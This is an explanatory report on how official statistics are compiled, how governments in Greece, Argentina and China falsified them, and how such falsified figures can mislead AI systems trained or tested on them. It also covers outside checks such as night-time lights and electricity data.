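# The integrity of official statistics and government AI

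## How official statistics are made and how they reach government AI

Official statistics are figures that a public authority compiles and publishes about a population, an economy or a territory, such as the number of residents or the inflation rate. In most countries, a statistical office produces the main ones. It collects some of the data through its own surveys and takes the rest from administrative records, which are data that other agencies collect in the course of their work, such as tax files, police reports and benefit claims. Governments use these figures to set budgets and pensions, and now also to build AI systems. Some governments have falsified the figures. The effect of a false number on an AI system depends partly on the stage at which it enters the production of a statistic, and partly on how the system uses that statistic.

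### From a shop shelf to a headline rate

The UK's consumer prices index (CPI) is a convenient example because its producer, the Office for National Statistics (ONS), documents nearly every step of how it is made. The index tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services that households buy. According to the ONS, the government's inflation target is based on the CPI, which also helps to set rises in pensions, wages and benefits.

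Official statistics start with data collection. ONS obtains about 150,000 prices a month from a local collection built around 141 shopping locations. It does not announce the collection dates in advance, in case retailers change their prices to influence the index. A contracted company does most of the collecting. *Corruption in statistics production*, published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, lists bribery and bid rigging among the risks of outsourcing data collection.

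Collectors type each price into a hand-held device, which shows a warning if the price has moved too far since the previous month. For most goods the limit is 33 per cent either way, so a packet of tea bags that cost £8 in May passes in June at anything from £5.36 to £10.64. Head-office staff then run similar checks, along with one that compares each price change with the changes in other quotes for the same item and flags the outliers. They accept, correct or reject whatever the checks flag, and a senior analyst approves the final set. These checks work well against slips such as a misplaced decimal point. They would do little against someone who cut every price by 3 per cent, since each quote would stay inside its range and the outlier limits would shift with the prices.

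Altering enough individual prices to change the headline inflation rate takes many accomplices. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran Argentina's consumer price index until the government replaced her in 2007, told Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, that reaching a chosen rate this way is close to impossible. Tampering at later stages takes fewer people.

One of those stages is weighting. ONS staff turn the quotes into thousands of small indices, each for one group of products and often for one region, and then average these upward, level by level, until a single number remains. Every step upward is a weighted average:

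I = (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each I on the right is a lower-level index, and each w is the share of spending that goes on it. The weights rest mostly on estimates of household spending, which ONS says reach the price statisticians a year late and need adjusting for price changes since. Suppose the basket held only food, up 20 per cent, and clothing, up 2 per cent. The index would rise by 11 per cent with equal weights, but the same price changes would raise it by only 7.4 per cent if food had a weight of 30 per cent and clothing 70 per cent.

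Missing data offer another way to distort the index. When staff cannot calculate one of the small indices, they assume that it moved with the rest of its group. For example, if other rice prices rose by 2 per cent, they raise a missing rice index from 110 to 112.2. A rule that throws out "abnormal" rises would therefore lower the result both by removing high quotes and by lowering the average that staff use to fill gaps.

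The last stage is publication, where officials can alter the final number, withhold it, or publish it where few people will notice. A person can change the CPI during collection or checking, through the weights or outside data used to calculate it, through the rules for gaps and exclusions, or at release.

In March 2026 ONS began using supermarket till records for about half of the grocery market, replacing 25,000 hand-collected prices a month with what it estimates to be about 300 million price points. At the same time it stopped publishing individual price quotes for food, drink and tobacco, and now publishes aggregate figures instead. Editing a few of the 300 million price points would not bias the index, but outsiders have lost some of the data they could use to recompute it.

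### Falsification, suppression, error and revision

Falsification means deliberately recording, altering or calculating a figure so that it misstates what it is meant to measure. In 2009, senior officials in the Greek finance ministry's accounting office changed a figure for interest payments from €495 million to €45 million before it reached the statistical service. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* takes this case from a report by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

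Suppression means withholding, delaying or ending a statistic because its content is unwelcome. According to press accounts, the US Justice Department posted one of its own reports online in 2005 but declined to issue a news release about the finding that police treated Black and Hispanic drivers more aggressively in traffic stops.

Official statistics can also be wrong because of honest mistakes. The UK's transport department sent ONS faulty data that overstated how many vehicles paid the tax rates for newly registered ones. As a result, ONS (2025) published April's inflation rate as 3.5 per cent, when correct data would have given 3.4 per cent.

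A routine revision is a planned change to a published statistic as more complete data arrive. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes a preliminary version of the chained CPI, one of its price indices, revises it quarterly, and publishes the final version 10 to 12 months after the first.

A reader who sees only the numbers cannot easily tell these apart, because they differ in intent and procedure. It is also not always clear what counts as falsification. International manuals permit several methods for many indicators, and Aragão and Linsi found, in the three scandals they studied, that governments more often exploited this latitude than forced the release of a number that statisticians knew to be wrong. Choosing a convenient method from those permitted is falsification only if the resulting figure misleads, and competent statisticians may disagree about whether it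 does.

An acknowledged mistake can stay in the data. ONS's policy is not to revise the CPI in such cases, so the April figure remained at 3.5 per cent with a note beside it, and a month later ONS (2025) compared May's 3.4 per cent with that figure. Full Fact's *Did inflation drop last month?* (2025) reports that the BBC said inflation had "held" while Sky News reported a slight fall. A program that downloads the series without the note gets the wrong April figure.

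### How a model learns, and how people test it

Many prediction systems learn from examples labelled with the value the model should predict. For example, a model that estimates poverty from satellite images may be trained on an image of each district, labelled with the district's official poverty rate. The program starts with arbitrary internal settings, predicts a rate for every district, measures how far each prediction is from its label, and adjusts the settings slightly to narrow the gap. After many rounds, the predictions are about as close to the labels as adjusting the settings can bring them. Training compares the predictions only with the official rates, not with actual poverty.

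A model could do well on its training districts by memorising them, so developers keep some districts out of training and test the model on those. Testers treat the official rates for these held-back districts as the correct answers. If the model's predictions come close to those rates, it has learned a pattern that carries over to new cases.

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT start instead with pretraining, in which they learn from a very large body of text by predicting each next word. The actual next words in the text serve as the labels, including any official figures.

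### Four routes into AI systems

Official data can serve as labels, inputs, a retrieval source, or an answer key for AI systems. Governments were using it in all four ways in 2025 and 2026, though some examples involve the records used to compile a statistic rather than the published figure.

Statistics Spain, the Spanish statistical office, has a model that picks out the survey answers most worth rechecking, because staff cannot recheck them all. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model was trained on past records for which the office held both the raw answer and the value that staff had validated. The model estimates the probability that a raw answer is wrong, and multiplying that probability by the number of people the respondent represents gives a priority score. The office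 has used the method on the social-class variable in its part of the European Health Interview Survey. Because the training treats the validated values as correct, the model would learn to flag honest answers if staff in earlier years had changed such answers to suit a minister.

Inputs are the data a model reads to produce its output. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Official Statistics*, by Johnson and Williams, describes how a statistics unit at the IRS, the US tax authority, has used a model to improve the industry codes that taxpayers enter on their returns. The returns are the inputs, and the model was trained on records that staff had already corrected. In 2026 the US National Center for Health Statistics described similar work on linking records from different files. A false input can do damage even if the training data were accurate, because the model applies a sound rule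 to a wrong number.

Retrieval means looking up data when someone asks a question, so that a model can answer from it. India's statistics ministry (MoSPI) opened a retrieval service on 6 February 2026, according to Rediff's *MOSPI Launches Model Context Protocol Server Beta* (2026). The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting AI programs to outside data, and MoSPI's *eSankhyiki MCP Server* page gives an address that users can enter in Claude, ChatGPT and similar tools. The AI program then lists the available datasets, browses the indicators in one, gets the filter options (such as region or year, where available) and fetches the numbers. The first release covered seven data products, including the consumer price index, as Construction World's *NSO Launches MCP Server to Make Government Data AI Ready* reported. Outlook Business' *India's Official Statistics Are Getting an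 AI Makeover* relays a report that the ministry eventually wants a language model trained on the country's official data.

Such services are useful because language models often answer questions about data from outdated or unverified material. In *SDG monitoring in the AI era*, the UN Statistics Division wants statistical offices to act as the verifiable source of record. A direct connection helps when a model would otherwise misquote the office, but if the office's own figure is false, the model will repeat it accurately and cite an official source.

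Statistics Spain again provides an example of the answer key, this time at the level of single survey records. Barragán and colleagues describe a way to use any prediction algorithm to fill in values for people whom a survey did not reach. To measure the algorithm's error, they split the sample at random, train on one part, predict the other, and compare each prediction with the recorded answer. They repeat this over many splits and average the results. This estimate of error is valid whatever assumptions the algorithm makes. In a simulated population of 1,000, the method's squared error was less than half that of a standard survey estimator. The recorded values in a simulation are true by construction, but a recorded answer in a real survey may be wrong about the person it describes, and the estimate does not include that error.

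### AI inside the statistical office

Statistical offices have also begun to use AI to produce the figures, which adds another point at which a number can change. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks official statistics against a code of practice, concluded in its *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) that AI use in official statistics is still limited, and mainly for research, testing and administrative support. One tool at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), Survey Assist, helps sort survey responses into standard categories. OSR also found that nobody has a full view of how much AI the UK's statistics producers use, and it asked the National Statistician's Office to set out how existing standards apply.

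The US Census Bureau has gone further in one task, assigning industry and occupation codes to people's written descriptions of their jobs. In 2012 software coded about 30 per cent of cases and clerks handled the rest. Language models now spare the clerks roughly 500,000 cases a year, Lynda Laughlin of the Bureau told a 2026 meeting that the US National Academies helped to convene. This account comes from *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully* (Gerard, 2026), which reports what speakers described and does not count how many agencies use AI or what they use it for. David Matteson, who directs the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, warned the meeting of "optimizing the wrong thing extremely well". Laughlin cautioned that an agency must know where a model's errors concentrate and how they affect the published statistics.

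### When one supplier provides the data and the key

Matteson was discussing honest agencies, but a state that falsifies its statistics is a harder case. Suppose a government understates poverty in its poorest districts by ten percentage points, so that a true rate of 30 per cent is published as 20. It trains a model on the published rates and tests it on published rates from other districts. A model that has learned the falsified pattern might predict 21 per cent for such a district, and the test would record an error of one point. A model that predicted the true 30 per cent would show an error of ten points, and the developers would reject it. The test cannot reveal the falsification because the state supplies both the training data and the figures used to check the predictions.

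An ordinary test of an AI system cannot show that the official statistics it was trained on were falsified, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. It could come from a measurement that the authority reporting the figure does not control, such as satellite images of lights at night. It could also come from inside the statistical office, if the office has professional independence, the freedom to choose its methods, content and release dates without political direction. A statistical audit, in which an outside body examines a country's figures and their sources, might also expose the falsification, as might the rules that governments set for their own AI. Few studies follow an AI system trained on a series that later proved false, so most of the evidence on whether any of these would work comes from related cases.

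## Case reports: how governments have falsified figures

Investigators have documented a few falsifications in enough detail to show who changed the numbers and how. Three of the best known concern Greece's budget figures, Argentina's consumer price index, and the revenue and output figures of Chinese local governments. EU officials published an item-by-item account of the Greek figures, but outsiders know about the Argentine and Chinese cases mostly from statisticians who lost their posts, rival estimates and the authorities' own admissions.

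### Greece: the deficit and the debt

EU treaties ask member states to keep the government deficit below 3 per cent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year) and government debt below 60 per cent. Twice a year each country sends Eurostat a report with its figures for past years and a plan for the current one. In Greece, the National Statistical Service compiled the report, taking many of the numbers from the General Accounting Office, a branch of the finance ministry that kept the state's books. Eurostat could question the report but had no power to audit the books behind it.

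After an incoming Greek government ordered an audit of the public finances, Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) first made clear how far Greece had understated its deficit. Greece had reported deficits of 1.8 per cent of GDP for 1999 and 1.7 per cent for 2003, but the revised figures were 3.4 and 4.6 per cent. The revised deficit exceeded the EU's 3 per cent limit in every year from 1997 to 2003, and Greece joined the euro during that period.

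Three items explain almost nine-tenths of the revisions for 2000 to 2003. The largest in most years was military equipment. Greece had told Eurostat that it had full information on the value of weapons delivered, but the deliveries were confidential and the accounts included only a small part of them. The second item was the surplus of the social security funds, which statisticians had estimated from an old survey and fragile assumptions. The third was tax revenue, which Greece recorded when it assessed the taxes. It was supposed to subtract the share it would probably never collect, but it subtracted far too little, so the accounts included money it never received.

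Greece also used currency swaps to reduce its reported debt. It owed money in dollars and yen, and EU rules required it to convert those debts into euros at the year-end exchange rate, which had moved against the euro. In December 2000 and June 2001 it agreed swaps with Goldman Sachs at an older, more favourable rate. According to Goldman Sachs's published account, this cut the stated debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3 to 103.7 per cent of GDP. The bank recovered its loss on the swaps through a separate long-term interest rate contract with Greece. *Revealed*, a 2003 article in the trade magazine Risk, exposed the arrangement and described it as in effect a long-dated loan.

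It is hard to say whether this was falsification. The bank maintains, as the Greek government did, that the swaps complied with Eurostat's principles at the time. But the debt figure understated what Greece would have to pay. Greece did not declare the 2001 swap to Eurostat until 2010, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eurostat Wants More Access to EU Gov't Accounts*.

Misreporting continued after the 2004 revision. The table shows how the deficits for 2008 and 2009, as a percentage of GDP, changed in successive reports.

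| Date of report | Deficit for 2008 | Deficit for 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 5.0 | 3.7 (plan) |
| 2 October 2009 | 5.6 | – |
| 21 October 2009 | 7.7 | 12.5 (forecast) |
| April 2010 | – | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | 9.4 | 15.4 |
| October 2011 | 9.8 | 15.8 |

The figures for April and October 2009 come from the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), those for 2010 from the financial news agency MNI (2010), and the last row from Eurostat's *Euro area and EU27 government deficit at 6.2% and 6.6% of GDP* (2011).

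The 2008 column is a better guide to the falsification than the better-known right-hand column, because 2008 was over before Greece reported any of the figures for it. The reported deficit for that year almost doubled between the first report and the last. The right-hand column exaggerates the falsification because the 3.7 per cent was a plan for a year that had barely begun, and by October the economic crisis and overspending in an election year had pushed the real deficit up.

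The Commission reviewed the 2008 figure item by item and blamed the General Accounting Office for three cases of deliberate misreporting. The office hid €450 million of spending by changing the interest figure, counted a €210 million receipt from cancelling a swap as income, and treated €300 million left over in government accounts it had closed as new revenue. In each case it had the correct information by April 2009. According to the European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010), the office's staff told Eurostat that the facts about the closed accounts existed in April but that their superiors never sent them to the statistical service.

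Greece's statistical service also changed figures. Its survey showed about €3.3 billion of unpaid hospital bills for 2005 to 2008, but it recorded only about €2.3 billion. When Eurostat asked about hospital debts in April 2009, Greece sent documents from the health ministry certifying the lower amounts. In early October the service also altered a figure for EU grants, citing new information on applications. The agency that handled the grants said the data on applications had never changed.

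Between April and 21 October 2009, Greece raised its reported 2008 deficit by €6.3 billion. The accounting office's three items come to €960 million, or about 15 per cent of the increase. The Commission attributed a further €650 million to an honest overestimate of tax revenue and could not explain a €600 million fall in the social security surplus. The largest item was €2.6 billion for hospitals, nearly all of it added on 21 October. The finance ministry had told the statistical service to add €2.5 billion of hospital debt to 2008, although nobody knew the true total or which years the bills belonged to. The statistical service objected, and the Commission called the decision wrong. The new government therefore probably recorded some of the debt in the wrong year while correcting its predecessor's figures.

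The second exposure began when the head of the statistical service contacted Eurostat repeatedly between 16 and 21 October to complain of political interference. He said that he had received new figures putting the 2008 deficit at 6.7 per cent, that officials had told him to hold them until the accounting office had met the minister, and that he was then ordered to send different ones regardless of his objections. Eurostat refused to validate the resulting figures.

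The correction took another year. Eurostat sent several missions to Greece in 2010, and in November it accepted the revised figures for 2006 to 2009 as reliable, according to the European Commission's *Quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011). That month MNI reported the debt for 2009 as 126.8 per cent of GDP. The accounts that Greece sent to Eurostat (2011) the following April include an entry for the Goldman Sachs swap. By then the EU had given Eurostat the power to examine the source data behind national figures. In 2013 prosecutors charged Andreas Georgiou, who headed the Greek statistical office when the correction was completed, after employees accused him of inflating the deficit, according to Protothema's *Prosecutor says Greece's former statistics boss is guilty* (2017).

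### Argentina: the consumer price index

Early in 2007, Argentina's government replaced Bevacqua, the head of the consumer price index at the statistical office, INDEC, and over the following months it moved or dismissed other members of the price team. Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, had pressed the team for the names of the shops its collectors visited, which were confidential by law. The government had money as well as reputation at stake. It had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index, so unreported inflation reduced what it owed.

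The size of the falsification is easier to establish than the method. If Bevacqua was right about individual prices, the tampering that mattered took place at a later stage. Kroese (2025), the chief statistician of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writes in *Instilling Trust through Statistics* that by 2007 private analysts put inflation at up to three times the official rate. He adds that the statistical office lost its credibility and that capital left the country.

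A small understatement each month is enough to produce a gap of that size. If prices rise by 2 per cent a month and the office publishes 0.7 per cent, annual inflation is 26.8 per cent but the official figure is 8.7 per cent, which is roughly the threefold gap that the analysts described. After five years at those rates, an index that started at 100 would officially stand at about 152 when its true value was about 328. Using the official index to adjust wages for inflation would then overstate their buying power by a factor of more than two.

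The false prices also distorted other statistics, including the poverty rate. INDEC counted people as poor if their income fell below the cost of a basket of goods, so understating prices lowered the count. It published a poverty rate of 4.7 per cent for the first half of 2013 and then stopped publishing one. When it resumed, the rate for the second quarter of 2016 was 32.2 per cent. Part of the difference reflects a new method and three more years of economic trouble, but the earlier figure would be a very bad label for training a model to predict poverty.

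The falsification came to light almost at once because private economists and some provincial governments kept their own price indices, which rose much faster than INDEC's. In 2011 the government fined consultancies that published such estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whose office protected them, began publishing an average of the consultancies' figures every month. The IMF censured Argentina over its data in 2013.

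After a change of government in December 2015, INDEC's new managers suspended the index, rebuilt it and began publishing again in mid-2016. They left the false figures available rather than replacing them with recalculated ones, and attached a warning that users should treat the series published between January 2007 and December 2015 with reservations.

### China: local output and revenue

In China, falsification often starts with city and county officials, whose superiors judge them partly on growth and revenue. These officials alter source records, such as a company's output report or a local revenue ledger, so the figures are already false when the statistical office receives them.

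Some Chinese local governments have admitted to large overstatements. In January 2017 Chen Qiufa, governor of the north-eastern province of Liaoning, told the provincial legislature that cities and counties there had fabricated fiscal data between 2011 and 2014. State media put the overstatement of revenue at about 20 per cent. A year later the region of Inner Mongolia said that 40 per cent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 was false, along with 53 billion yuan of revenue. The Binhai New Area, a development zone in the city of Tianjin, then cut its 2016 output from about 1 trillion yuan to 665 billion. Officials there attributed the cut to a change of method, because the zone had previously counted companies that were registered there but did business elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell from the revised total how much of the reduction was due to fabrication and how much to the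 old counting method.

These cases became public because the authorities themselves announced them, often after inspectors from Beijing had raised doubts. Inner Mongolia and Binhai restated their figures, and China's National Bureau of Statistics took over the calculation of provincial GDP. Economists disagree about how much local exaggeration affected the national growth rate.

In September 2024 China's national legislature also revised the Statistics Law, which already forbade officials to alter figures or order others to do so. The revision made preventing and punishing statistical fraud a legal duty of local governments and tightened the assessment of leading officials on their statistical work. It gives officials a reason to fear discovery, but it does not remove the targets that encourage them to falsify figures.

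In June 2026, Beijing publicised cases of local governments falsifying figures. Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going*, reports that Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, overstated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. The city had given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. It then assigned each plot a value, from 840,000 to 500 million yuan, and the companies paid the finance department "allocation fees". The department recorded the fees as revenue and returned the money to the companies as compensation for land. One plot went through this process 18 times.

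Nanning did not need to enter any false numbers. The companies really paid the fees, so an auditor who compared the revenue ledger with bank receipts would have found that they matched. Only someone who also traced the money leaving the city's accounts would have seen that the city had earned nothing.

Officials in Jiuquan, Gansu province, falsified a category rather than an amount, labelling a landscaping project as flood control and water pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds. The other case, from Zhejiang province, involved hidden government debt. The disclosures do not show whether the revised law works, because the false revenue belonged to the financial year in which the legislature revised the law. A publicity campaign against false achievements would also produce cases whether fraud was rising or falling.

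### When officials regard false records as useful

Liu and boyd (2026) argue in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* that treating a false figure as a failure somebody should have prevented, as the Greek, Argentine and Chinese accounts do, misses why officials keep producing such records. Between 2019 and 2021, Liu spent ten months in three neighbourhood and village committees in a northern Chinese city, which the paper calls Meritown, and conducted 108 interviews. boyd spent four years studying the US Census Bureau's 2020 census and conducted 103 interviews. They compared notes and identified four moments at which a record moves closer to the truth or further from it.

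The first is creation. Meritown had to document volunteering, such as cleaning streets or making dumplings for the elderly. An event counted only if it had more than 15 people and lasted more than 90 minutes, with photographs and phone-app check-ins as proof. Most of the events did happen, but they were usually shorter and smaller than required, so staff exaggerated the length and attendance and asked passers-by to stand in the group photograph. During the pandemic they used photo-editing apps to add masks to people's faces. In November 2021 one committee found an app that removes objects from pictures and used it to erase the rubbish from a photograph of a village dump instead of organising a clean-up.

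Some American census workers have also invented whole households. The Census Bureau throws out such data and punishes the workers it catches. Other workers have entered answers that people did not give because the software left them less choice. One worker often met people who insisted that they were Puerto Rican, not Hispanic or white. The software required an answer on both race and Hispanic origin, so she marked them as white and Hispanic and added Puerto Rican as a subcategory.

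Records are corrected when someone higher up checks them. Census staff who find a three-year-old listed as the parent of a 37-year-old assume a mistake and swap the two. For decades they also changed the sex of one partner when two men reported that they were married. In Meritown, correction could make honest records false. Before an inspection in June 2021, provincial officials asked for signature sheets that the city had never required, and staff spent weeks forging five years' worth of signatures for events that had taken place.

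Liu and boyd use the word "collusion" for cases in which the checker knows that a record is wrong and lets it pass. In September 2021 a township official visited a Meritown committee to see a volunteer event that it had reported as under way, and found that the volunteers had already left. Instead of reporting the committee, she warned a staff member that a higher inspector might be less forgiving and gave the advice to "fake something that is more convincing!" Her superiors wanted impressive totals, and small, plausible lies were the easiest way to supply them.

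Their American example of collusion is an attempt that failed. The Census Bureau has long undercounted some groups, including Black and Hispanic families and young children. It proposed to correct the count by statistically adding records that matched no particular person, which would have made the total more accurate. The Bureau needed outside support, and lost it when Republicans began to argue that the method would create fake people to benefit Democrats.

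Augmentation is further processing that moves individual records away from the facts. It can be accidental, as in Meritown's villages, where older staff wrote lists by hand and township staff misread them. It can also be deliberate and improve the result. People tend to round their ages to numbers ending in 0 or 5, so the Bureau adjusts some ages to smooth out the bulges. When a household does not respond, the Bureau fills it in from other information, which is called imputation. Utah sued to stop this after the 2000 census. A senior demographer at the Bureau explained to the Supreme Court that leaving such a household blank amounts to counting it as zero people, and the Court sided with the Bureau.

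Liu and boyd conclude that whether a record is fake depends on who is looking at it, where it is in the process and what that person wants from it. Their slogan is "all data are fake, but some are useful". They want agencies to judge data by its purpose, label where each value came from and keep a history of edits.

In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk, posted that tens of thousands of people were claiming benefits although they were over 115, under five or not yet born. Musk told his followers that taxpayers were funding fraudulent claims by fake people. Nobody was receiving benefits through these records. Agencies had created them as "pseudo claim records", with deliberately implausible birth dates, for anti-fraud work that the US labour department encouraged. DOGE had assumed that each record stood for a person. A fraud-detection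 model given the same table without an explanation could make the same mistake.

The argument groups together two very different practices. The Census Bureau imputes because a household that did not answer still has people in it, so imputation brings the published total closer to the real population. Meritown's edits moved the published total further from the hours that people volunteered. Because imputation is useful for making the statistic a better description of the country, it is poor evidence that officials value what data do over what data represent. The Bureau also reports its error rates, and opponents could challenge its method in court, whereas Meritown's system worked only as long as inspectors did not look closely.

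It is also too easy to show that a false record serves a purpose, since Greece's deficit figures did too. It matters more whose purpose it serves. In Meritown, the people who benefited were the officials whose work the figures were meant to measure, and even some of them suffered. A township official told Liu that he was "so tired of faking things" and doubted every other figure the state produced. The paper acknowledges the exhaustion, cynicism and loss of trust within government.

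Liu and boyd could answer that they are not asking anyone to relax scrutiny, and that some questions have no outside fact to get right. That is fair for the Puerto Rican respondents, since no measurement could settle whether they are white. But somebody does owe the unpaid hospital bills, so figures for them can still be true or false. Liu and boyd's more useful lesson is that judging a single record requires knowing how officials produced it, because an absurd record may be part of an honest system, as the pseudo claims were, and a tidy one may be forged, as the signature sheets were.

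### What exposed cases leave out

Each of these cases is known because somebody revealed it. Greece's two big revisions both followed a change of government, when new ministers had reason to blame the deficit on their predecessors. Argentina also rebuilt its index under a new government. Chinese authorities chose which local cases to announce. Liu saw falsification that nobody had exposed, but only because he worked in the offices every day. Falsification that suits successive governments, or is too small to conflict with other evidence, may never become public.

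The number of known cases depends on how many falsifications there are and how likely each one is to be exposed. Ten known cases could mean about 11 falsifications with a 90 per cent chance of exposure, or 100 with a 10 per cent chance. The ten cases alone would not show which is right. The chance of exposure also varies between countries. Argentina had private economists who kept their own price indices and an opposition willing to publish them. A government without such critics might falsify more and have fewer scandals.

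The Greek case suggests that the chance of detecting falsified figures can be low even under close attention. Between 2004 and 2009 Eurostat visited Greece ten times to examine its deficit figures and published doubts about them five times, far more often than for any other member state. Greece was also the only country to receive its special methodological visits. The Commission admitted that these checks had failed to detect the level of interference, and that the rules assumed good faith and made no provision for deliberate misreporting. It nevertheless concluded that the problem was specific to Greece. That may be true, but Eurostat had used the same tools to examine other countries less closely, so the lack of findings there is weak evidence that their figures were sound.

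Inspecting a random sample of records would give a better estimate, because the share of false records in the sample would indicate the share overall. This would work only if the officials being inspected had no say in how the inspection was done. In Meritown, the township official who asked for more convincing fakes also said that she had persuaded the inspectors to reduce their inspections from five committees a month to two.

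## Outside checks: detecting false figures from other data

Officials who falsify a figure rarely control all the other data that move with it. Economic growth usually brings more street lighting, electricity use and tax revenue, so a researcher can compare a suspect growth rate with any of these. Such a check can expose falsification that nobody has admitted. But it measures only the gap between the reported figure and the one the researcher expected from the other data, and that expectation may be wrong even if nobody falsified anything.

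### Lights at night

American military weather satellites, built to detect clouds, also record the lights of towns. Researchers have yearly brightness scores from 1992 onwards, on a scale of 0 to 63, for points about a kilometre apart across the globe. In 2012 the economist Vernon Henderson and colleagues found that a country's GDP rises by about 0.28 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the brightness of its lights, a ratio economists call an elasticity.

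Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, tested whether the elasticity is the same under different political regimes. Governments can alter GDP figures but not satellite images. If a given increase in light comes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, exaggeration is one possible reason. The regression, a calculation that finds the best-fitting relationship between several quantities, is:

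ln(GDP) = μ + δ + φ₀ ln(lights) + φ₁F + φ₂F² + φ₃(F × ln(lights)) + error

F is a country's score from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, rescaled to run from 0 (most free) to 6 (least free). μ takes a separate value for each country and absorbs permanent differences, such as how much of its land is desert. δ does the same for each year, which removes the effects of worldwide booms and changes of satellite. φ₀ is the elasticity in the freest countries, and φ₃ is how much the elasticity rises with each one-point increase in F. If nobody exaggerates growth, and lights track growth equally well everywhere, φ₃ should be zero.

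An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (2018), covers 179 countries from 1992 to 2008 and estimates φ₀ at 0.238 and φ₃ at 0.012. When lights grow by 10 per cent, the freest countries therefore report about 2.4 per cent more GDP. The least free report about 3.1 per cent more, because their elasticity is 0.238 + 6 × 0.012 = 0.31. That is about 30 per cent more growth for the same increase in light. The published version extends the data to 184 countries and to 2013, and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A summary under the same title by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2 per cent as 2.7 per cent.

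Autocracies could report more growth for each extra unit of light without falsifying their figures if more of their growth came from activities that emit little light, such as farming. The terms φ₁ and φ₂ allow for fixed differences between regimes, but not for differences that widen as an economy grows. Martinez therefore added the changing shares of different industries, the growth of cities and access to electricity to the calculation, and the gap between regimes remained. The gap also did not come from the poorest countries or from those with weak statistical offices.

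The circumstances in which the gap appears are better evidence of manipulation. It is larger in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries that qualified for the World Bank's grants and cheap loans, it emerges only after national income passes the level at which that aid ends. Below that level, a government has a reason to look poor. The gap also appears only in investment and government spending, which statisticians calculate largely from the government's own accounts, and not in private consumption, exports or imports, which can be checked against household surveys or trading partners' records. An innocent explanation could account for one of these patterns, since a dam or a barracks adds to public investment without adding much light, but it is much harder to think of one that accounts for them all.

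The evidence is weaker when Martinez compares each country only with itself as its regime changes. In that comparison, the most autocratic regimes exaggerate growth by a factor of 1.22, against 1.39 in the comparable calculation across countries. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

An average across autocracies also cannot show that a particular government falsified its figures. Martinez concluded that China had substantially exaggerated its growth, but cited five studies that found either no manipulation or an understatement of growth. One of these, by the economist Hunter Clark and colleagues, also relied on night lights.

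Lights are a rough measure of changes in an economy. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, report that lights are far better at showing which places are richer than which are growing. Across three studies of American and Chinese counties and states, the elasticity between places was 10 to 28 times the elasticity over time. The paper also recalculates how much of the variation in a country's GDP over time Henderson's model explains. The share falls from 77 per cent to 21 per cent when trends common to all countries are removed.

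Part of the reason is that satellites now pass over at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, when most shops and restaurants are dark. In one experiment, researchers lit up wilderness areas with banks of 1,000-watt lamps, and the older satellites detected them on only half the nights. The light that satellites record increases mainly when a new area is lit, such as a suburb with new street lamps, and a lit area rarely goes dark again. If output falls by 5 per cent in a recession while the street lamps stay on, the satellite data will be consistent with a false report of zero growth.

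Better sensors solve some of the problems with satellite data on night-time lights. Regan (2025) compiled a yearly series from 1992 to 2023 that corrects for three known faults: the brightest city centres all register the maximum value, light spills over into neighbouring areas, and successive satellites give different readings. In several low-income settings, the corrected series predicted local development better than the raw one, particularly over time and at fine scales.

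In the countryside, however, the problem seems to be the lights themselves. *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space* (Gibson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of sensors in 1,460 rural Chinese counties. The newest sensors can pick out a single village. In Sidi, in Shaanxi province, they recorded light at the village crossroads 12 times as strong as in the fields three kilometres away, while the oldest sensor recorded only 1.4 times as much. Yet the newer sensors did not consistently improve predictions of farm output, poverty or tax revenue. Checks that rely on lights are therefore weakest in farming regions, where a government might want to hide poverty.

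Researchers also use lights to look for suspicious cities within a country. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks Chinese cities by light and by reported GDP, then subtracts each city's GDP rank from its light rank. A city that is 60th for light but 40th for GDP scores 20, which the paper treats as a sign of possible over-reporting. The method doesn't assume an exact relationship between light and output, but a city of software firms would score highly even if it reported its GDP honestly.

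### Electricity and taxes

Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, once ran Liaoning, the province that admitted in 2017 to fabricating fiscal data. According to an American embassy cable, he smiled as he called its GDP figures "man-made". He preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. In 2010 *The Economist* combined the three into a "Keqiang index".

*Juking the Stats* (Wallace 2014) compares GDP growth with electricity growth in Chinese provinces. GDP growth makes headlines and affects officials' careers, while electricity figures attract less attention, so officials have less reason to falsify them. The two can also diverge without falsification, because a province that moves from steelmaking to services needs less and less electricity per yuan of output. Wallace therefore compared the gap between them in ordinary years with the gap in years when a province's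 leadership changed and officials had most to gain from good numbers, and found that it was larger when the leadership changed.

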